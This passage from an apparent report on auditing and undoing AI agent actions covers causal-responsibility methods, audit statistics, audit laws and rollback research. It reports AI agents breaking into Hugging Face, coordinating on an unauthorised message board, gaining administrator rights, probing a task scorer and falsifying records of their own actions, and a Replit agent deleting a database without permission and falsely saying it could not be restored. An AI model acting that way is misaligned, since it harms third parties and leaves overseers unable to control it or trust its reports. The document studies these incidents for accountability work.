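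The lender uses a hosted model, so its investigator would have to repeat the replay many times and estimate the risk. She makes n runs with the suspected cause and n runs without it. If q₀ is the share of runs that end in refusal with the cause and q₁ the share without it, the software reports the cause only if

q₀ − q₁ ≥ δ + 2ε, where ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of reporting a cause whose true effect is smaller than δ. Suppose α is 5% and n is 100, which makes ε about 0.148. The agents refuse the loan in 90 of the 100 runs with the debt objection and in 40 of the 100 without it. The measured difference is 50 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 20.4 to 79.6 points. If the agreed margin δ is 20 points, the software reports the objection as a cause. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 3,500 runs of each kind.

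The agents refused the loan in 40 runs without the objection, so they might have refused this applicant even if the debt agent had made no mistake. The 5% also applies to each suspected cause separately, so an investigator who tests many causes is more likely to blame one wrongly.

The provider may also have changed the model since the refusal, so Audita reports how closely the actions in the replays match those in the record. A poor match is a sign that the investigator is no longer testing the system that made the decision.

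### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A party can cause a harm without being at fault for it. Du and Chen borrow the structure of negligence law and report, for each party, which duties it had, whether it breached them, whether the breach contributed to the harm, and how serious the harm was. An auditor would make the same findings about the lender's agents.

| What happened | Agent | Breach of duty | Causal grade |
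|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient errors | Income agent | Yes | 1/2 |
| Two sufficient errors | Debt agent | Yes | 1/2 |
| Objection that arrived too late | Fraud agent | Yes | 0 |
| Objection that arrived too late | Debt agent | Yes | 1 |
| Check that never took place | Review agent | Yes | 1 |
| Check that never took place | Debt agent | No | 1 |

Audita finds a party culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the harm. The fraud agent is not culpable, because it broke its rules without affecting the refusal. Nor is the debt agent in the last row, which contributed to the refusal without breaking any rule. To count the missing check as a possible cause, the software needs a list of the checks each agent must make, so that it can identify any that are absent from the record.

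Whether an audit finds anyone culpable can depend on who writes that list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duty standard, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the lender had never required anyone to compare dates of birth, the missing check would not be a breach, and the audit would find nobody culpable. A lender that writes its own list could therefore keep its duties light. Du and Chen conclude that every verdict must come with the standard used to reach it, which at least lets a regulator object to it.

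The findings also concern whoever holds a signing key, and in the loan case most key holders are programs. Someone must still connect each agent to the company responsible for it.

### How Audita performed in tests

Du and Chen measured responsibility error, the total difference between the grades a method gives and the correct ones. In one experiment, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked together on school mathematics problems, and they deliberately introduced faults. The average error was 0.159 for a version of Audita that had no access to the correct answers to the problems, 0.223 for a method based on Shapley values, which divide credit among the members of a team, and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. With the weakest of three models, the Shapley method had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 against 0.111.

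The comparison with the judge is less impressive than it looks. Under Du and Chen's definitions, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible for 138 of the 145 failures, and a judge that names one culprit can't express that. The correct grades also came from the theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so the experiment shows that Audita applies the theory well, but not that a court or an independent panel would divide responsibility the same way.

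They also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated workplace with several robots. Audita's error was zero on all five main types of incident, while the judge that read the whole record at once had an average error of 0.303. A separate program determined the correct grades by rerunning the simulation with commands removed. It shared no code with Audita's grading software, but it applied the same definitions.

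The clearest difference appeared in 300 incidents that were nobody's fault. Audita named no culprit in any of them, while the judges named one in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". The difference matters to a provider or credit agency that an investigator might wrongly accuse, and it doesn't depend on how finely one grades responsibility.

Du and Chen based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those accidents had two independently sufficient causes. They took that case from legal and philosophical writing. The calculation that gives each agent one half is valid under its own assumptions, but the benchmark is not evidence that such cases are common.

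In other tests, which involved dishonest parties, forged messages never changed Audita's verdict because they failed the signature check. Without signatures, the same forgeries made Audita blame an innocent party in all 450 trials. If someone deletes a message, Audita gives a range instead of a single grade. In the two-error refusal, deleting the debt agent's objection would change the income agent's grade from 1/2 to a range from 1/2 to 1, because the remaining evidence would no longer rule out that the income agent acted alone.

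An insider with a valid key can make its harmful act conditional on a routine message from an innocent agent, and then cite that message. In that case, the message really is a cause of the harm. In 600 trials, such attacks raised the innocent agent's grade to 1 every time, but Audita never found that agent culpable, because the agent had breached no duty.

Audita's advantage disappears when nobody can rerun the system. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41–51% for judges using the same model.

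### What the method assumes

Du and Chen's work is a preprint, and apart from the Who&When comparison, its evidence comes mainly from simulations and test systems they set up themselves. They have not tried Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. The search for causes also slows as the number of possible causes grows, taking about one second with eight and about a minute with fourteen.

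The guarantees depend on three assumptions, and a lender would struggle to meet at least two of them. Investigators must be able to rerun every component exactly, which a hosted model usually prevents. All influence between agents must also pass through recorded messages. If the debt agent changes a customer record and the decision agent later reads it, no message records that influence. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita failed to attribute responsibility amounting to 0.157 on their scale, though it didn't assign any of it to innocent parties.

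The remaining assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. A thief with the debt agent's key could send a false objection, and Audita would attribute it to the debt agent.

However good the records are, no standard for finding fault can be both sound and complete if agents can make honest errors. A standard is sound if it never faults an agent that followed its duties, and complete if it faults every agent whose wrong answer caused the harm. Suppose the debt agent follows all its duties but misreads an ambiguous entry in the credit file, and the lender refuses the loan as a result. A sound standard must clear the agent, but a complete one must fault it.

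Du and Chen prove this for any auditor, human or machine, who has only the record. The contradiction follows almost directly from the definitions. Their more practical result is that, under certain conditions, applying a sound standard that also caught every harmful wrong answer would require working out the correct answers. The auditor would need evidence from outside the record, such as confirmation from the credit agency that the debt belongs to someone else. That evidence could prove the refusal was a mistake, but the debt agent would still have breached no duty.

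## Independent audit and access to evidence

An auditor needs the holder's permission to see evidence from outside the record, such as the credit agency's confirmation that a debt belongs to someone else. The lender and the provider might let her use the agent, read its logs, examine the model, or see company documents and question staff. Each kind of access supports different conclusions.

### What each level of access reveals

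An auditor who can only query the agent submits invented applications and reads the replies. She can estimate how often the agent refuses a certain kind of applicant, or submit one application twice with only the applicant's sex changed. Like the black-box tests of providers, these queries show only how the agent behaves at the time of the test. A lender that recognises the test applications can also handle them more carefully than real ones.

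Logs cover real applicants. The auditor can read the reason recorded for each refusal, count how often clerks overruled the agent and look for similar cases. Her findings depend on what the lender recorded and who picks the entries. If the lender chooses which 200 decisions she reads, her findings apply only to those 200. She should draw the sample herself, from a log whose completeness she can check at least in part.

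Access to the model's internals means access to its weights and activations. With a copy of the weights, the auditor can fix the seed, change one line of the application and run it again. She can also check which model ran, using the methods that require a trusted copy, and test whether the activations encode the applicant's sex when the application doesn't state it. If they do, the information was available inside the model, but the decision didn't necessarily depend on it. The weights don't contain the lending policy that the lender's staff put in the prompt, or their reasons for choosing it.

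An auditor needs access to internal documents and staff as well as logs. If a lender's AI agent misread payslips, for example, an internal test report might show that the lender had known about the problem for six months, which could turn an honest error into a breach of duty. Employees can explain how a dataset was assembled, which outsiders easily misunderstand. But they may want to protect themselves or their employer, so the auditor still needs the logs to check their accounts.

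### General behaviour and single events

Auditors examine the agent's general behaviour to find out how often it makes a certain mistake, or whether it treats groups differently. They can plan the audit in advance, choose a random sample and run the agent as often as their budget allows. An investigator of one event is trying to find out what happened to one applicant. She starts after the harm, with whatever records have survived, and wants everything connected with the event rather than a random sample.

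A system's good average performance doesn't settle whether it handled an individual case correctly, and one proven wrongful refusal is little evidence of how often such refusals happen. Many legal audits instead check whether a company followed its own procedures, which can be poor even when the company follows them perfectly.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the auditor counts a refusal as a failure if the lending policy doesn't allow the ground for it. She runs the agent on n applications drawn at random from those the lender receives and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

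(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the auditor can say the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. She needs about 3,000 to say it is below 1 in 1,000. The earlier figures for identical results, 45% after five runs and 5% after 59, come from the same formula.

The bound means that if the rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty of this size would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower. If one run fails, the auditor needs a larger test to support the same claim, about 4,700 runs in total to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. She should fix the number of runs and the treatment of failures beforehand, because extending or restarting a test until the figures look good will understate the rate.

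Even if an audit finds an error rate below 1 in 1,000, a lender with 100,000 applications a year could wrongly refuse almost 100 people.

### Repeated runs on the same applicants

Three thousand runs are much weaker evidence if they cover only 30 applicants, with 100 runs each. Suppose the agent always misreads payslips from foreign employers, and 5% of applicants have one. The chance that 30 randomly chosen applicants include none of them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In that case, all 3,000 runs show no failures, and the auditor who applies the formula reports a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 5%. With 3,000 different applicants, she would almost certainly have found the fault.

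In this example, the repeats add nothing, and the correct sample size is 30, which gives an upper bound of 9.5%. At the other extreme, if every applicant has the same chance of a failure on each run, the repeats are as good as new applicants. Most systems will fall somewhere between. For m applicants with k runs each, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent runs as

n_eff = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

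where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between applicants. It is 0 if all applicants face the same risk and 1 if each applicant gets the same result every time. With 30 applicants, 100 runs each and ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 59.

An auditor cannot estimate ρ for failures from a test that found none, because the outcome never varied. She should either use the number of applicants as her sample size or spend her budget on new applicants from the start. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much chance alone changes the outcome for one person.

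### Chance and differences between groups

The auditor needs that measurement to tell whether the lender treats women worse than men. Suppose she runs the applications of 200 women and 200 men ten times each. The agent refuses the women in 36% of runs and the men in 30%. If she treats the 2,000 runs in each group as independent, the 6-percentage-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.9 points, which looks like clear evidence of unequal treatment.

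But most applicants got nearly the same answer in all ten runs. She calculates that 80% of the variation lies between applicants and only 20% between runs on the same applicant. The effective sample is about 244 runs per group instead of 2,000, which widens the interval to between −2.3 and 14.3 points. The women in her sample may have had weaker applications. She needs more applicants, because more runs on the same ones would hardly help.

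She could also remove the differences between applicants by submitting each application in two versions that differ only in the stated sex. With 200 applications, ten runs of each version and the same variation between runs, a gap of 6 points would have an interval of about 1.3 points on either side, provided the change had a similar effect on every application. Most of the error would then come from random variation between runs, which more runs would reduce.

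The paired test detects a direct response to the stated sex, but it misses an agent that penalises career breaks, which more women than men have. Comparing real groups would detect that penalty, but the auditor must then decide which other differences between the groups, such as income, the lender may legitimately take into account.

The lender's log can't replace either test. It normally contains one decision per applicant, which is enough to compare groups but not to separate chance from differences between applicants. To do that, the auditor must rerun at least some of the applications on the same version of the agent that made the original decisions.

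### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and describes in unusual detail how they reached them.

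They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed more at learning how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked than at stealing the answers.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, after their first report raised questions about the data, and for two more in mid-August, after their second report pointed out that the data was incomplete. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

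OpenAI gave the investigators the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

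That last restriction limits what the report can establish about causes. Without access to the model, nobody outside OpenAI could replay the events with a suspected cause removed. The finding about motive rests on what the agents wrote in their messages to one another and in their reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its behaviour. The number of messages that fit the finding makes it plausible, but they are all the same kind of evidence.

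### Incomplete and falsified records

OpenAI changed how it selected the transcripts between visits. It found the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that set would have overstated how common participation in the attack was. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which added a set of 1,196 transcripts that partly overlapped with the first.

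To check how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that gaps in individual transcripts reduced the share they could see to a little over 90%. A sample of 100 is too small for a much more precise estimate. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, by the rule for clean runs, up to 3% of messages on the board could still have come from agents they had never seen.

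An automated search also found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because the search missed cases that they found by other means. The 7% counts transcripts with at least one false entry, so the share of all entries that were false is far lower. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but those would be hard to find.

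The message board raised a similar doubt because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent a hash of the board's contents to an outsider, as with the audit trails described earlier, the investigators could have checked at least the messages sent before agents gained those rights.

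### An AI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, or even in a year. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and then checked what they could by hand. The model's reports alone came to more than a thousand pages.

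The model made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues took some time to notice. It left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart and invented differences between two datasets it was comparing. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change under a harmless-looking description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

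The investigation also had a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which summarised the evidence, had run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Running a second model from another developer over the same files might have caught some of the errors. An auditor of the lender would face the same choice of model on a smaller scale, since reading a year of decisions also takes software, and the cheapest option may be the model that made those decisions.

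### Who controlled the inquiry

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the dates. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to one of its systems on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July.

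The scope therefore excluded much of what an outsider might want to know. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, possible attacks on other targets, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or its plans to prevent this from happening again. They could not say how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Within the scope, they never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

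OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It cited intellectual property for both changes. The investigators kept one safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not disclose. They wrote that it had not.

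OpenAI argues that these arrangements protected its trade secrets while giving outsiders a great deal of access. It told the investigators that the transcripts themselves were unredacted, raised the limits on their use of its models when they asked, and supplied more data each time they found a gap. The investigators consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

The case against these terms is that the company under investigation set the period, selected the data and made the final decision on what became public. The investigators acknowledge that they need good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging others from allowing such inquiries. They say this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The terms were also narrower than those Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had proposed two months earlier for regular risk reviews.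 Under that proposal, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), evaluators would have to keep confidential information secret but could generally publish anything else, including their concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

The critics have the better argument about who should decide the scope, even if OpenAI acted in good faith. The third visit, which produced most of the transcripts, happened because OpenAI agreed to it. A less willing company could have ended the inquiry after two days, leaving the investigators with 285 selected transcripts and no right to more.

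### Audit duties in late 2026

Laws and voluntary commitments now settle some of these questions in advance, though mainly for regular audits of the largest developers. The table compares them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the company must open | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | All materials reasonably necessary, under its security rules | A published summary and redacted report; possible civil penalties |
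| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, at market rates | Nothing | No set penalty; a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405, register from 2029 | The client, from registered auditors | The client | No duty on the client | A report to the client; no set penalty |
| EU AI Act, powers from August 2026 | The European Commission | The Commission | Documents, and access to the model up to its source code | Orders to reduce risks or withdraw the model; fines |
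| White House accord and evaluator pledges | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule | No set penalty |

Illinois is the only American state whose law on frontier models, those trained with the most computation, requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of the developers its law covers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires them for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its requirement to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's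 internal controls.

The independence rules address the most obvious conflicts: neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid harsh findings. The developer can also make her work on its premises and restrict her note-taking and copying. An outsider at OpenAI might face similar restrictions, but in Illinois the auditor has a legal right to the materials she needs.

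The state learns less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, among other things, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as the reasons for redaction allow. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

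A bad finding brings no automatic penalty either. Only the Attorney General can sue under the law. If the finding shows that the developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

California considered a stronger approach in SB 813 and then withdrew it. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have set up a state commission to write safety standards. The trade association BSA welcomed the removal of the commission and its standards on 24 August,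 but still called the remaining framework premature.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. No company has to use one, and the office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. If a company is sued over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The verification organisations must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at each client.

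AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers, and members of the public can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case for enforcement. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version drops this waiting period and forbids auditors only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

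The European Commission's powers are the only ones in the table that take the choice of auditor away from the company. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, the kind the lender's agent runs on, and can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order an evaluation when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Article 93 lets it require the provider to reduce such risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for breaking the underlying rules. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so how well they work is not yet known.

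The remaining commitments depend on the companies' goodwill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. An embedded evaluator could see problems that an annual auditor misses, but a company that can end the arrangement at will has the same control over its evaluators that OpenAI had over its investigators.

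None of the American measures gives outsiders a right to investigate after an incident. Illinois requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. These rules help the loan applicant even less, because the Illinois audit concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the Commission's powers concern the provider's model, not the lender's decision. Unless the lender volunteers for an audit, she has to rely on whatever powers a financial regulator, a data protection authority or a court has to make the lender open its records.

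## Undoing what an AI system has done

An audit may prove that the agent wrongly refused the loan, but the refusal stays on the applicant's account until someone changes it. The lender can restore an earlier state, for example by writing back the old account entry. It can also take a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction letter, which offsets the original action without restoring the exact earlier state. If the lender plans ahead, it can delay an action, for example by holding each letter for a day so that staff can still stop it.

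### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have captured that state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write the earlier state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The lender's account entry meets these conditions if the lender saved a copy before the update and only its own staff and software have read the new entry. An audit trail may show the previous entry, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to restore it. And once a credit agency has received a report of the refusal, the lender can restore its own database but can't undo what other lenders did with the information.

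Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest a rule for how freely an agent may act in each. In the loan case, the classes could look like this.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Reading the application |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved state | Act, then notify | Updating the account, if the three conditions hold |
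| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charging a fee that the lender can refund |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Leaving a search on her credit file that only the agency can remove |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act without approval | Sending the refusal letter |

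The agent's decision has no effect outside the model until the software records it or acts on it, so the decision alone belongs in R0. Fetching the credit file is R3 if the agency records the lender's search where other lenders can see it, as some do. A letter that is still in the lender's outgoing queue is R1 because staff can delete it, but nobody can reverse the disclosure once the applicant has read it.

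Researchers disagree about how to classify a message like the letter. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction fixes the applicant's belief about her application, but if she withdrew an offer on a house after reading the refusal, it may arrive too late for her to buy the house, and only damages could make up for the loss. The stricter label is therefore better for deciding whether the agent may act alone in sending the letter, though the lender should still send a correction if the letter was wrong.

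The classes don't measure harm. A refundable charge is only R2, but it could leave someone unable to pay her rent that week.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding tool deleted, without permission, a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. This was false, because Replit had saved copies of the earlier state, called checkpoints, and used them to reverse the deletion. The company then changed the agent so that it searches Replit's documentation before answering questions about restoring data.

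An agent's statement that an action is irreversible is therefore weak evidence, as are its stated reasons for a decision. An action can also be wrongly described as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested a documented undo command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It worked after an ordinary change, but during a merge of two versions it lost the markers that recorded the unfinished merge. A lender can't rely on an undo command without testing it under the conditions in which staff will need it.

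Replit controlled the system that held Lemkin's data, which made recovery easier. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Suppose the agent wrongly marks the application as refused on Monday, and on Tuesday a clerk enters the applicant's new address. On Wednesday the lender finds the mistake and restores Monday morning's snapshot, a saved copy of the whole account. This erases both the refusal and the new address.

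Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, and in some tests a colleague then made another edit. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Each test gave the same result on all four versions of the file.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
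| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No undo, both edits kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compares the result with the starting state would miss the loss.

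The lender can instead use a conditional update, which leaves the address alone and changes the status back only if it is still "refused". In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, these updates restored the right value when someone had changed a different row, but did nothing when someone had changed the same row. A person would then have to decide what the row should contain. The tests made one change at a time, so they don't show what happens if a clerk edits the account during the undo.

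Restoring a whole database can also erase evidence. If the audit trail is in the same database, restoring the snapshot removes both the refusal and its audit entries. The lender should keep the trail elsewhere and record the undo there as a new entry.

### Sagas and compensating actions

The standard method for undoing a series of actions comes from databases. A conventional database transaction either completes or has no effect, and it can lock the data it uses until it finishes. These locks make other users wait, which is a problem when a job takes hours. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas, which split a long job into small transactions. Each transaction takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction that reverses its effect as far as possible.

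If the job consists of transactions T₁ to Tₙ and transaction Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the lender's agent records the refusal, updates the account and then fails to send the letter. The software first corrects the account and then withdraws the recorded refusal. The account entry refers to the refusal, so if the software withdrew the refusal first and then crashed, the account would point to a decision that no longer existed.

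Sagas avoid long locks, but other people can see the unfinished work. A clerk who opens the account before the correction sees a refusal and may tell the applicant by phone, and no compensating transaction can undo that call.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted the method to teams of language-model agents. In its main example, agents book two flights, two hotels and a train. For each operation, the system records the inputs, outputs, time and status, the model's stated reasons, and the action that would compensate for it. It also records which bookings depend on which others. If a train booking fails, the system can use these records to cancel the bookings that no longer make sense and replan only that part of the trip. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees, so she may not get back everything she had before.

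SagaLLM relies on a language model to plan the work, write the code that carries out the plan and find the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the recovery to ordinary software.

1. Before the agent uses a tool, the software writes the call to a log and marks it as pending. Afterwards, it marks the call as completed or failed.
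2. If a call fails, the software tries again when the fault looks temporary. Otherwise, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If neither works, the software uses the log to reconstruct which actions depended on which, and undoes the dependent actions first.
4. For each action, it finds the compensating tool and fills in the details from the original call. To cancel a flight, for example, it needs the confirmation number that the booking returned.

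A developer can specify the compensating tools in the agent's settings or in each tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to identify them. Perera and colleagues relied on this last option in most of their tests, so their results still depended partly on whether the model identified the right tools.

### When a compensating action fails

If a compensating action fails, RAC stops the rollback and reports the error to the user. Suppose the agent updated the account and then charged a fee. RAC would try the refund first. If the refund fails because the applicant has closed her card, the account update stays in place, even though the software could have reversed it. Staff then have to finish the rollback by hand, using the log.

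If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it also assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that may need more work. It would be dangerous for the lender because no tool can unsend the letter, so RAC could report a completed rollback while the applicant still believed she had been refused. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat every unrecognised action as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but doesn't hide the letter's effect.

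On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97–100% of cases, compared with 45–90% for an ordinary agent. Declining a task and leaving nothing behind also counted as success. In a harder test, agents had to book flights for three people. The third booking was rigged to fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one, and two ordinary agents in none. When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs.

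Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run. But none of the systems reliably cancelled two bookings, even in a simulation built for the purpose. Systems can also undo too much. In another test, run without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up.

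Undo is easier when one organisation controls everything the agent changes. *STRATUS* (NeurIPS 2025) describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud computing services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the system saves a checkpoint before each repair, and an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, latest on top. A measure of the fault's severity determines whether the repair stays or the undo agent reverses it. After a reversal, the agents can try something else. The lender has no comparable measure for a refusal, because nothing in its systems gets worse when it turns down a good applicant.

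There is little evidence from real use for any of these methods. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliable computing, found that the evidence for practices such as STRATUS's rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks. Most of the research concerned storing and retrieving that information, and the survey calls rollback "the rarest capability".

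### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent programs save checkpoints of the agent's own state, such as the conversation so far, and return to the latest one after a crash. Restoring this state doesn't reverse anything the agent did elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a restored agent can end up making a second payment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed answer and crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid. It sends another $500, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

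Banks and payment companies guard against ordinary retries by checking the reference number. When a conventional program retries a payment, it sends the same number, and the bank ignores the duplicate. A language model generates the request afresh and may produce a different number, in which case the bank treats the two requests as separate valid payments. This variation, which also prevents an auditor from reproducing a decision, can make someone pay twice. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a simulated bank, duplicate payments occurred in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. They also found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 widely used agent programs.

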